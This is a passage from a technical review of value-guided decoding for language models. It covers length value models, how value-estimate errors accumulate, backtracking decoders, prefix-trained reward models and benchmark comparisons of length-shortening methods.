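$$\hat l = \frac{\ln(1+V)}{\ln \gamma}$$

For the prompt whose responses take 100 or 500 tokens, the correct value of −0.52 converts to 243 tokens, although the average length is 300. The gap grows as the possible lengths get further apart. If half the responses took 100 tokens and half took 3,000, the correct value would convert to about 331 tokens, although the average length would be 1,550.

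The curve 1 − γ^l flattens as $l$ grows, so a very long ending moves the average value much less than it moves the average length. Zhang and colleagues prove that the converted length is always below the expected length unless the remaining length is certain. An operator who reserved memory based on the converted length would therefore reserve too little on average, even with a perfect value model.

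### Which sign makes responses shorter

The printed formula shortens responses when β is positive, but Zhang and colleagues use negative β to shorten them, saying that it favours "tokens with lower predicted values (shorter expected horizons)". Their rule for enforcing a minimum length picks the lowest value because lower values mean longer continuations, which contradicts that explanation if both use the same scale.

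The code resolves the contradiction. *LenVM guided sampling optimization summary*, which accompanies May 2026 changes to Zhang and colleagues' official implementation, includes the guidance routine. The routine multiplies each candidate's probability by the exponential of a coefficient times $\sigma(z)$, with no minus sign in front of the sigmoid. A neighbouring routine converts a value $v$ to a length as $\ln(1-v)/\ln\gamma$, so $v$ is the positive quantity $1-\gamma^l$ and grows with remaining length. A negative coefficient therefore shortens responses.

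The experiments are consistent with the code, since a coefficient of −200 reduced the average response on AIME 2025 problems from 6,595 tokens to 5,611. The paper's β = −200 therefore corresponds to λ = 200 on the scale from −1 to 0, and the mistake affects only the written description. A developer who used both the printed scale and the negative β would get longer responses.

### How the pressure fades with distance

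Another property of the tilt follows directly from the formula. This is a derivation, and Zhang and colleagues do not report it as a result. If the remaining length is nearly certain, a candidate's log-weight changes by $-\lambda(1-\gamma^l)$. Differentiating with respect to $l$ gives the penalty for each additional expected token:

$$\text{pressure per token} \approx \lambda\,(-\ln\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,l}$$

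At λ = 100 and γ = 0.997, the pressure is about 0.30 at the end of a response, 0.12 with 300 tokens remaining and 0.003 with 1,500 remaining. If one of two candidate tokens leads to a 50-token detour, the tilt divides that token's weight by about 290 when 300 tokens remain, but lowers it by only 14% when 1,500 remain.

With one fixed coefficient, the pressure to finish is therefore strong near the end of a response but barely discourages detours early in a long one. When the remaining length is uncertain, the value depends mostly on the chance of finishing soon, so a token that somewhat shortens a very long continuation raises the value only slightly. A larger γ spreads the pressure more evenly. At γ = 0.9998 and λ = 200, the pressure is 0.040 per token at the end, 0.030 with 1,500 tokens remaining and 0.013 with 5,600 remaining.

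The code in *LenVM guided sampling optimization summary* also has a `value_bias` mode, which fades much less. It tilts by $z$, the network's output before the sigmoid. For a known remaining length $l$, $z = \ln\big((1-\gamma^l)/\gamma^l\big)$, and its slope with respect to $l$ is $-\ln\gamma/(1-\gamma^l)$. At $\gamma = 0.997$, the slope falls only from 0.0051 with 300 tokens remaining to 0.0030 with 1,500 remaining, and it never drops below $-\ln\gamma$. The default mode instead multiplies the candidates' average value by a chosen factor and solves for the coefficient that produces this new average, so the coefficient varies from one prefix to the next.

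### An exact rule for penalising length

The same value model could also support a rule with a guarantee for whole responses. This too is a derivation from LenVM's definitions. Suppose the aim is to sample from the base model with each response weighted by γ^length, so that every extra token multiplies a response's weight by γ. Let length exclude the end-of-sequence token. Because V is the average of −(1 − γ^l), adding 1 gives

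$$1 + V(s) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\gamma^{\,l} \mid s\big]$$

This is the average exponentiated reward from the whole-response rule, with minus the length as the reward and −ln γ as the steering coefficient. The logarithm of 1 + V, divided by −ln γ, is therefore the soft value of length at that one coefficient. The exact next-token probabilities are

$$q^*(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{\gamma\,\big(1+V(s,x)\big)}{1+V(s)}, \qquad q^*(\text{end} \mid s) = \frac{p(\text{end} \mid s)}{1+V(s)}$$

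Ordinary tokens get the factor γ(1 + V), the end token keeps its original weight, and the denominator rescales the probabilities. To check the rule, multiply the probabilities along a response $y$ of $n$ tokens. Each 1 + V in a numerator cancels against the next denominator, which leaves

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\gamma^{\,n}}{1+V(\text{prompt})}$$

The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so the weights are exactly γ^n.

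LenVM's exponential tilt differs from the exact rule. The exact rule multiplies the original probabilities of "Therefore" (0.3) and "Wait" (0.7) by factors in the ratio 0.86 to 0.41. This raises the probability of "Therefore" to 0.47, compared with 0.80 under the tilt at λ = 5. If remaining lengths are certain, the exact rule also penalises a 50-token detour equally at every stage of the response, because γ^50 does not depend on how many other tokens remain.

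However, the exact rule has no adjustable coefficient. At γ = 0.997, a response loses half its weight when it is 231 tokens longer, and a stronger penalty would need a value model trained with a smaller γ. The exact rule would also need very accurate values near −1. With 1,500 tokens remaining, 1 + V is only 0.011, so an error of 0.005 in V would change a token's weight by almost half. Under the tilt at λ = 5, the same error changes the weight by about 2.5%.

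### How well remaining length can be predicted

Zhang and colleagues first tested predictions from the prompt alone. For each new prompt, they sampled 64 responses, averaged the returns and converted the average back to a length. Using this length as the target keeps the conversion gap out of the value model's measured error. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the target.

| Value model size (parameters) | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
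|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17.0% | 29.0% | 33.0% |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 24.0% | 27.2% |
| 7 billion | 11.0% | 19.5% | 23.0% |
| 14 billion | 10.4% | 17.0% | 19.8% |
| 32 billion | 9.8% | 14.9% | 17.1% |

Most of the improvement on mathematics comes by 7 billion parameters, while code and instruction following keep improving beyond that. But these percentages describe the typical response to a prompt, and predicting the length of a particular response is harder because it also depends on the base model's random token choices.

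A second test used the lengths of individual responses. Its baselines came from Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), who predict length from the main model's internal activations. Their prompt-based method averages the activations across the prompt, giving more weight to positions where the model is less certain of the next token. A companion method also uses the response so far. All methods predicted the length of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to mathematics problems.

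| Method | Information used | Relative error | Average error (tokens) | Within 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Prompt | 32.6% | 228 | 35% |
| LenVM | Prompt | 26.9% | 194 | 43% |
| Xie and colleagues | Prompt and response so far | 26.7% | 219 | 31% |
| LenVM | Prompt and response so far | 15.1% | 156 | 61% |

LenVM was more accurate in both settings, and its advantage was larger once part of the response had been generated. This matters for steering, which needs a forecast at every token. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the discounted target, because LenVM is a separately trained language model, whereas Xie and colleagues add a small prediction head to a model whose weights stay fixed.

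Much simpler predictors can also recover information about length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A linear probe predicts a number as a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. One probe predicted the total length from the last prompt token, and another predicted the remaining length at every token of the response. To test whether the second probe learned anything from the response itself, they compared it with a countdown that starts from the first probe's prediction and subtracts one per token. They also included a constant guess, the median remaining length for the dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average errors in tokens were as follows.

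| Dataset | Constant guess | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (reasoning problems) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The per-token probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of the three models and the datasets, and beat the countdown by more than one token in 13. So in most cases the response so far contains usable information about length that the first probe did not extract from the prompt. Llama's per-token probe did no better than the countdown on MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts-1k.

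Merzouk and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was unavoidable. On GSM8K, each of ten responses to the same prompt differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The constant guess for total length was off by 58.7 tokens and the prompt-based probe by 42.3, so the probe closed 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and the 34.8-token spread. Prompt length and word frequencies alone accounted for about half of the probe's improvement.

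The probes' accuracy depended heavily on their training data. Those trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess on a different dataset in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. All these results exclude responses that reached the maximum length before ending, so they provide little evidence about the longest outputs.

Adding the probe's direction to Llama's internal activations also made its GSM8K responses longer or shorter, which is a way to control length without a value model. A probe is less practical for the tilt because the base model would have to process each candidate token to produce the activations the probe uses. LenVM can score the candidates with a smaller model.

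A third source of forecasts is speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft module propose several tokens that the main model then checks together. In *OUTLETS*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a length predictor to the draft module, reasoning that the module's activations already represent upcoming text. The predictor estimates the logarithm of one plus the remaining length, a target similar to the strongest alternative in LenVM's comparison. They report lower errors than those of predictors based on separate small language models or on the main model's activations.

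On ShareGPT, a set of chat conversations, the average error fell from 80.6 to 67.6 tokens as generation proceeded. Some of that fall could occur without new information, because if a response outlasts its original forecast, a simple countdown stays at zero and its error shrinks as the response nears its end. Wen and colleagues excluded responses longer than 2,048 tokens, so their error figures are not directly comparable with those for LenVM or the linear probes.

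### Words that change the forecast

If a response proceeds as expected, each new token lowers the predicted remaining length by one. To find tokens that do something else, Zhang and colleagues compute a temporal-difference residual, which compares the value before a token with the value after it:

$$\delta_t = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma V_t - V_{t-1}$$

The residual is zero when the forecast falls by exactly one token. Zhang and colleagues describe positive residuals as shifts towards longer responses, but on the printed scale positive residuals indicate shorter ones. The switch of scale that explains the negative β would also explain this discrepancy. From 8,000 mathematics examples, they collected tokens with residuals above 0.01 or below −0.01. These tokens included familiar markers such as "wait" and "therefore", as well as "perfect", which was associated with shorter responses.

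Tokens near the end of a response cross the fixed threshold more easily. At γ = 0.997, with 300 tokens remaining, a token has to add about eight tokens to the forecast remaining length to cross it. With 1,500 remaining, it has to add about 790. A "wait" early in a long solution could therefore add hundreds of tokens without appearing on the list.

Merzouk and colleagues measured how their probe's forecast of remaining tokens changed when the word "Wait" appeared. In 1,287 GSM8K responses from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, "Wait" appeared 55 times, and the forecast rose by an average of 72.8 tokens. At comparable positions without the word, it fell by 0.7. The forecast rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens, and no other token type had a larger average increase. The forecast could still be far off. In one example, it rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800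 remained.

Merzouk and colleagues caution that the probe may be responding to the word "Wait" rather than detecting that more work lies ahead. An exact value would avoid this ambiguity because it averages over the base model's continuations after "Wait" at that prefix. A learned value has to generalise from other prefixes, and all 55 occurrences of "Wait" were in responses where the probe's errors were above the median. The probe's forecast after "Wait" may therefore include extra length due to the type of problem where the word tends to appear. If so, steering away from "Wait" would save fewer tokens than forecast.

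## What errors in the value estimate do over a long response

Value-guided decoding uses a learned value estimate at every token, and that estimate is never exact. An error too small to matter in one choice can therefore considerably change a response of several hundred tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues show how fast errors accumulate when the aim is to sample from the whole-response optimum, and which errors do not accumulate.

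$W(s)$ is the average exponentiated reward when the base model continues from prefix $s$. The exact rule multiplies the probability of each token $x$ by $W(s,x)$. If every response is either allowed or forbidden, $W(s)$ is the chance that the base model, continuing from $s$, produces an allowed response.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the base model writes strings of letters, picking a, b or c with equal probability each time, and only strings without a c are allowed. With exact values, the decoder never picks c and picks a or b with probability 0.5 each. Now suppose the estimate of $W$ is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. The decoder then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524.

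Over 400 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 200 to about 209.5, with a standard deviation of 10. The usual measure of the damage is total variation distance, the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At 400 letters, the distance is about 0.37 by a normal approximation. Over 2,500 letters, the expected count rises by about 60, the standard deviation is 25 and the distance reaches 0.77. At that length, someone shown a single string could tell whether the exact or the faulty decoder wrote it about 88% of the time.

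The excess of a's grows in proportion to length, but random variation grows only with the square root of length. To keep the distance at 0.37 over 2,500 letters, the error would have to fall from 10% to about 4%.

The faulty decoder still never writes a c, so all its outputs are valid, but the error changes how likely each one is. The distance would be just as large if the estimate favoured a after some prefixes and b after others, instead of always favouring the same letter, even if each letter still made up half of the text.

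With the exponential tilt, a larger λ magnifies errors. A candidate's weight is off by 10% when λ times the error in its value is about 0.095. This takes a value error of about 0.01 at λ = 10. For LenVM at λ = 200 and γ = 0.9998, it takes an error of about 0.0005, or two to three tokens of remaining length near the end of a response. LenVM's forecasts are usually off by far more than that. But an error shared by all candidates cancels, and a network that scores nearly identical prefixes probably makes similar errors on them. How fast guidance drifts depends on errors in the differences between candidates' values, so the published prediction errors are weak evidence of it.

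Errors can also remove the effect of guidance. In a second example, the tokens are 0 and 1, equally likely under the base model, and the target picks 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose the value estimate lags by one token, giving each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. Both tokens then get the same score, and the decoder picks 1 half the time, exactly like the base model, even though every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. Something similar could happen in a mathematical solution if a slip becomes obvious only on the next line. The estimate then reflects the slip, but too late for an ordinary decoder to take the token back.

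### Errors that do not add up

The accumulation comes from a cancellation that fails. At each step, the decoder divides by the sum of $p(x \mid s)\,W(s,x)$ over all next tokens. With exact values, this sum equals $W(s)$ and cancels against the factor from the previous step, as in the exact rule for penalising length. With an estimate $\hat W$, each prefix leaves behind a factor of

$$\frac{\hat W(s)}{\sum_x p(x \mid s)\,\hat W(s,x)}$$

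In the three-letter example, this factor is 1.1/1.05 ≈ 1.048 after an a and 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952 after a b. The factors multiply, so a string with 220 a's and 180 b's gets about 4.3 times its correct probability, and one with 180 a's and 220 b's gets about a tenth of its correct probability.

If an estimate makes this factor equal to 1 at every prefix, errors don't accumulate, however wrong the estimate is. Such an estimate is exact for a different objective, which gives each finished response the weight $\hat W(y)$, and the decoder samples exactly from that objective's optimum. The remaining error depends only on how much the two objectives' weights for finished responses differ. If the weights are always within a factor of 1.1 of each other, no response's probability is off by more than a factor of 1.21, at any length.

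If the 10% premium instead applies only to finished strings that end in a, and every earlier prefix gets the exact average of what follows, the decoder favours a only at the last letter. The total variation distance is then 0.024, whether the string has 400 letters or 2,500.

A network trained by regression fits each prefix separately, so its estimates need not have this property. To guarantee it, Rohatgi and colleagues describe training a second language model and defining the change in $\hat W$ at each token as that model's probability divided by the base model's. Because the second model's probabilities sum to one, the factor is always 1. They suggest that this explains why, in earlier experiments, values of this kind guided token choices better than values from a separate network.

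However, the guided decoder just reproduces the second language model, so the developer has in effect trained a new model. The guarantee also holds at only one strength, because raising every ratio to a power generally breaks the equality. A learned LenVM has no such guarantee, so the exact rule for penalising length would hold only approximately.

### A decoder that can erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy for ordinary value networks is VGB, a decoder that sometimes steps back. It treats all possible partial responses as a tree and walks around it at random. From a prefix $s$, the possible moves have these weights:

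- adding token $x$ has weight $p(x \mid s)\,\hat W(s,x)$, as in ordinary guidance;
- erasing the last token has weight $\hat W(s)$.

The decoder rescales the weights to sum to one and uses them as probabilities to draw a move. Half the time it makes no move, which is an assumption of the convergence proof. It can only add a token when the response is empty and only erase one when the response is complete. For complete responses it uses the true reward when available, for example from a program that checks the answer.

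If a prefix is overvalued, the walk moves to it too often but also gives too much weight to stepping back from it, and the two effects balance. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix and its one-token extension equally often in both directions, and the rate of crossing is proportional to the extension's base-model probability times its $\hat W$. A complete response has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to $p(y)\,W(y)$, which is the target distribution. Errors at unfinished prefixes change only how much time the walk spends there.

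The balance also makes VGB slow. With exact values, $W(s)$ equals the combined weight of all forward moves, so the walk goes back as often as it goes forward and needs about $H^2$ moves to cover $H$ tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and the final rewards are exact, about $H^2$ steps bring the distribution over complete responses as close to the target as desired. But a run of that length may end on a complete response only about one time in $H$, so the decoder has to repeat it, for a total of about $H^3$ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses brings the total back to $H^2$. For a 400-token response, ordinary guidance takes 400 steps, while $H^2$ is 160,000 and $H^3$ is 64 million, before constants and logarithms.

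A second theorem does not require exact final rewards, only estimates that are accurate on average over the prefixes of responses drawn from the target. It needs about $H^5$ steps, and its guarantee is weaker. Most responses drawn from the target keep at least a fraction of their correct probability, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/H$.

### What VGB achieved in experiments

The version that Rohatgi and colleagues tested stops at the first complete response it reaches. This saves time but can bias the output, and the theorems do not cover this version.

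The clearest results come from a small language model trained to write balanced strings of mostly square brackets. The researchers gave it an unusual opening of 16 round brackets, which it rarely completed correctly, and trained a value network on 10,000 of its completions. The table shows results for 3,000 new completions per method, generated without access to the true rewards. "Plain guidance" uses the same values but never erases.

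| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Plain guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always keeping the highest-valued of eight candidates gave the best accuracy but produced only 18 distinct completions. VGB was nearly as accurate and kept the variety. The momentum version of VGB tends to continue in its current direction, so it wanders much less. But in a further test on 12 openings, standard VGB matched the target distribution better than plain guidance did, and the momentum version did not.

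Another artificial task reproduced the lag in the value estimate. Each block of four or five binary digits ended in a check digit computed from the others, and a string was correct only if all its check digits were 0. The value networks learned to recognise a bad check digit long before they could predict one from the preceding digits. After the earliest stages of training, VGB took less running time than plain guidance to find correct strings, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.

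VGB's benefit was narrower on real code. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Both decoders could check finished test cases, so every output was valid and only the distribution could differ. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the distribution of list lengths in these test cases with the exact target. The error was 92.2 for plain guidance and 69.8 for VGB, with standard errors of 6.6 and 8.0, so the gap is about twice its standard error. They suspect that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which biases a decoder that cannot backtrack. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and the share of distinct test cases.

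VGB's advantage in accuracy on this task also depended on giving the value network an average of the base model's activations over the response so far. The advantage disappeared when the network received only the activations for the latest token.

A last experiment used no learned values. The same base model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and without guidance it succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. Plain guidance blocked every token containing an "e" and produced phrases such as "two hamburgars", because it had no correct way to continue after "hamburg". VGB could abandon such a word, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent.

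None of these outputs was longer than about 50 tokens. The experiments therefore support the explanation of how errors arise, but they don't show that stepping back is practical at the lengths where accumulated errors do the most harm.

### Reward models that have seen only finished responses

One source of error is training that never covers unfinished text. Reward models usually learn from pairs of finished responses in which people preferred one to the other. Under the standard Bradley–Terry loss, a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ contributes

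$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

The decoding method ARGS (2024) scores prefixes with a reward model trained only on finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the scores such a model gives to prefixes can be arbitrary. The training loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so two models that agree on those scores fit the data equally well, even if they score prefixes differently. For example, a model could score every finished response correctly but give every prefix 0, and guidance would then have no effect until the final token.

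The theorem describes what training permits, but a real network may behave differently. A network processes finished and unfinished text with the same weights, so some of what it learned from finished text is likely to carry over to unfinished text. Liu and colleagues found this in experiments on summaries, where ARGS raised the average reward from 3.2 to 3.55. Values trained on prefixes raised it to between 4.05 and 4.3.

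Rashid and colleagues propose cutting both responses in a pair to the same length, at every possible length, and training the reward model to give the beginning of the better response a higher score. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that people would prefer the full response that begins with the first prefix. They report better results than ARGS and Controlled Decoding on three text-generation datasets, and results similar to those of methods that retrain the language model.

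Their fix removes the arbitrary scores but doesn't guarantee the cancellation that stops errors from accumulating. They prove that the new token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two optimal distributions, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter. Each length has its own objective, so the sequence of choices need not be optimal for any single objective.

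### Prefixes that the value model never saw

A value model trained on every prefix of the base model's responses can still fail, because guidance leads to prefixes that the base model rarely writes. Rohatgi and colleagues give an extreme example. The base model writes 40 random binary digits, and only responses that start with 20 zeros earn a reward. One continuation of those zeros earns so much more than the rest that it makes up half of the target distribution. Suppose the value estimate is exact for the first 20 digits but does not account for that continuation afterward. Its relative error, averaged over the base model's prefixes, is about one in a million, because the base model almost never writes 20 zeros. But the estimate contains no information about the continuation, so a decoder that relies on it can find that response only by luck.

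A value model with low validation error on the base model's responses may therefore still guide decoding poorly. Liu and colleagues designed Iterative Value Refinement (IVR) to reduce this problem by refitting the value model on guided responses. They compared value models by average reward, using a form of blockwise selection that keeps several candidates.

| Source of the values | Summaries | Dialogue |
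|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE-style training | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | 2.7 |
| IVR, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, both rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The first round uses only the base model's responses, so the last two rows show what the guided responses add. They helped clearly in dialogue but hardly at all on summaries. IVR also used more computation. Liu and colleagues estimate that its training took eight times as much computation per batch as the two single-round methods, but half as much as two methods that retrain the language model. More base-model responses alone would probably not have produced the same improvement in dialogue, because going from four to five responses per prompt in the first round helped only slightly.

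When the tilt was applied to individual tokens, IVR's advantage was largest at high KL divergence. On summaries, the other guided methods began to lose reward once divergence exceeded 0.4, while IVR reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8. A mismatch should do the most harm at high divergence, because a strong tilt takes the decoder furthest from the base model's prefixes. But these curves do not include the first-round model, so they can't separate the effect of guided responses from that of extra samples.

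The same reward model supplied the training labels and scored these results, so a decoder could have raised its score by exploiting the reward model's flaws. As a check, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare guided dialogue responses with the base model's. GPT-4 chose the guided response 77.5% of the time for IVR, 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 64.9% for FUDGE.

Two other results suggest that some mismatch between the base model and the value model's training responses is tolerable. A value model trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's responses raised that model's average reward by 11.8, and those of a 1-billion and an 8-billion model by 11.5 and 12.8. In a test with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, Liu and colleagues trained one value model on a safety-trained Llama's responses and another on those of an uncensored version. The second worked better for both models.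 It raised the safety-trained model's rate of safe answers from 92.9% to 97.5%, compared with 96.1% for the value model trained on that model's own responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's responses were better training data because they were more varied. With 200 test prompts, the difference between 96.1% and 97.5% is only about three answers, but the result fits the view that coverage of unusual prefixes matters more than a match with the base model.

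### Weakening the tilt on unlikely tokens

A decoder can also limit the harm from bad value estimates by restricting when it uses them or how strongly. For example, it can intervene only when a value falls below a threshold, or weaken the tilt on tokens with low probability under the base model. The exponential tilt applies at every step and, for a given value estimate, multiplies a token's probability by the same factor whether it started at 40% or 0.1%, so one large error can promote a token that makes no sense in context. Rare tokens also appear least often in a value model's training data.

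Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2026), in *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting*, replace the KL penalty behind the tilt with a family of penalties indexed by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the penalty is KL divergence and the result is the exponential tilt. At α = 0, the new probability $q(x)$ of a token with original probability $p(x)$ and score $g(x)$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{q(x)} = \frac{1}{p(x)} + c - \eta\,g(x)$$

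where η sets the strength, as λ does in the tilt, and $c$ is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. A token with probability 0.001 has a reciprocal of 1,000, so even a large score barely changes it. More generally, the change in a very unlikely token's log-probability is the exponential tilt's change multiplied by $p(x)^{1-\alpha}$.

At the settings used in the experiments, η = 1 for the exponential tilt and η = 48 for the damped rule (α = 0), the damped rule responds far less to high scores on rare tokens and far more to small score differences between likely ones. If a token with probability 0.001 gets a mistaken score of 5 and all other tokens get 0, the exponential tilt raises its probability to 0.13, and the damped rule raises it to only 0.0013. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the second scores 0.1 higher, the exponential tilt raises the second token's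 probability to 0.42, and the damped rule raises it to 0.81.

Block and colleagues tested both rules on repeated problem solving. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted a problem, received written feedback and tried again, for five rounds. The score measured how much adding the feedback to the prompt changed each token's log-probability, so it was not a learned value. The tests covered two code and two mathematics benchmarks, each with two ways of putting earlier attempts into the prompt.

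In all eight combinations, the exponential tilt beat prompting alone by 1.3 to 5.8 points of Pass@1, and the damped rule added another 0.1 to 1.4 points. Some of these further gains are no larger than the standard errors, but all eight are positive. On AIME 2025, the rate at which the model repeated an answer that the feedback had marked as wrong was 44% with prompting alone, 30% with the exponential tilt and 22% with the damped rule.

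These experiments are indirect evidence for value-guided decoding, because Block and colleagues used no value model and did not measure how errors grow with length. The damped rule protects against large errors on rare tokens, but the error in the three-letter example is small and affects two likely letters. Damping would therefore not remove it, and a setting as strong as η = 48 could make it worse.

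## Benchmark experiments on accuracy at shorter lengths

In the published tests, LenVM, which steers by predicted remaining length, shortened answers to competition mathematics problems by 15% to 52%, and accuracy fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points. It lost far less accuracy than methods that cut answers off or simply make stopping more likely. Its advantage over a prompt that asks for brevity is smaller and less certain, and retraining the model may do better than either.

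### LenVM against a hard token budget

Zhang and colleagues measured the quality-length frontier on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MathVista (mathematical questions about images). They sampled 64 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, and measured Pass@1 (the share of single sampled answers that are correct) at several values of λ, starting from zero.

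A filter called min-p limited candidates to tokens with at least 1% of the most likely token's probability. When the base model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, only that token remains and guidance has no effect. The filter also stops a large error in the value estimate from promoting a very unlikely token, however high λ is.

On all three test sets, accuracy changed smoothly with λ and stayed higher than with a hard token budget at the same average length. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, at an average of about 200 tokens, Pass@1 was about 63% with LenVM and about 6% with the hard budget.

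That gap is a poor measure of the value of guidance, because the baseline is so weak. Zhang and colleagues counted every response that the hard budget cut off as wrong. If a model's responses range evenly from 150 to 450 tokens, bringing the average down to 200 requires a budget of about 205 tokens, which cuts off 82% of responses. Accuracy then cannot exceed 18%, even if the model would solve every problem without the budget. The 6% therefore mainly reflects how rarely the 3-billion-parameter model finishes within about 200 tokens.

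A cut-off would be much harder to beat if the model had to give its answer at that point. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tested a reasoning model on problems from AMC, an American school competition. They interrupted the model once a measure of its confidence had levelled off and made it answer immediately. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 16% when it had to answer without reasoning.

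Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce shorter correct solutions and that LenVM makes them more likely. The 63% result supports this, since the tilt can only pick tokens that are already reasonably likely under the base model.

### Comparisons at matched lengths

Zhang and colleagues also compared LenVM with two other ways to shorten the responses of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A *budget prompt* told the model to solve the problem within B tokens, and generation stopped at B tokens if the model had not finished. *End-token adjustment* added a constant to the score of the end-of-sequence token at every step, which multiplied the odds of stopping by a fixed factor. They varied B and the constant, and paired each baseline result with the LenVM result closest in average length.

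| Test set | Baseline | Baseline tokens | Baseline Pass@1 | LenVM tokens | LenVM Pass@1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Budget prompt | 333 | 39.7% | 317 | 47.5% | 7.8 |
| MATH-500 | Budget prompt | 412 | 48.6% | 397 | 50.8% | 2.2 |
| MATH-500 | End-token adjustment | 307 | 28.6% | 306 | 45.6% | 17.0 |
| GSM8K | Budget prompt | 198 | 81.0% | 192 | 86.3% | 5.3 |
| GSM8K | Budget prompt | 211 | 86.9% | 207 | 87.9% | 1.0 |

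LenVM was more accurate in all five pairs and used slightly fewer tokens each time. End-token adjustment did worst, probably because it makes stopping more likely whether or not the solution is complete. If the end token has a probability of 0.0001 at each step of an unfinished solution, multiplying its odds by 150 raises the chance of stopping within the next 100 tokens from 1% to 77%. A length value instead affects earlier choices, such as whether to start a second check, so the response can still reach its answer before it ends.

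The budget prompt scored 1.0 to 7.8 points lower than LenVM, but some of that gap may come from the cap rather than the prompt. On GSM8K, the budget prompt's accuracy rose by 5.9 points when its average length rose from 198 to 211 tokens, whereas LenVM's rose by 1.6 points over a similar increase. The tighter cap may have cut off responses that had almost finished, which would explain the steeper rise. A prompt that asks for brevity without enforcing it would avoid this problem, but the comparison does not include one.

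The min-p filter may have helped LenVM too. At temperature 1, sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token, and one such token can ruin a calculation. Zhang and colleagues mention the filter only for guided decoding. If the baselines ran without it, LenVM had an advantage unrelated to length.

The tests also seem to have covered few questions. All ten accuracies in this table and all six in the next are multiples of 1/3,200, after rounding. That pattern fits 50 questions with 64 samples each, and would be very unlikely if the tests had used all 500 questions in MATH-500 and all 1,319 in GSM8K. With 3,200 responses, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of at most about 1.3 points from sampling alone. Sampling noise could explain the one-point gap on GSM8K, and the 2.2-point gap on MATH-500 is uncertain. The three other gaps are much larger than sampling noise would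 explain, but 50 questions may not represent the full sets.

### How many candidates the tilt needs

In another test on MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues kept λ at 100 and varied the size of the candidate set, K.

| K | Average tokens | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637 | 55.8% |
| 2 | 436 | 52.8% |
| 8 | 395 | 50.7% |
| 15 | 392 | 50.7% |
| 32 | 392 | 50.0% |
| 128 | 394 | 50.9% |

Allowing one alternative to the most likely token produced about four-fifths of the total shortening. Candidates beyond the eighth made almost no difference, because the tilt multiplies base-model probabilities, which are very low for rare tokens.

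The K = 1 row uses greedy decoding, because with a single candidate the tilt has nothing to reweight and the decoder always takes the most likely token. The other rows involve random sampling, so the K = 1 row isn't quite an unsteered baseline for them. Greedy decoding often scores higher than sampling at temperature 1 on mathematics, so part of the five-point fall may be unrelated to shortening. A clean baseline would sample from the same candidate set at λ = 0.

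With that reservation, the K = 1 row gives a rough idea of how much accuracy falls as answers get shorter. The results at K = 8 and above nearly match LenVM's 397-token result in the previous table, which suggests that both tests used the same model. If they did, accuracy falls by about 5 points from 637 to 397 tokens and by another 5 from 397 to 306, so the loss per token removed is nearly three times as large in the second stretch.

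### AIME 2025 and a model trained to be brief

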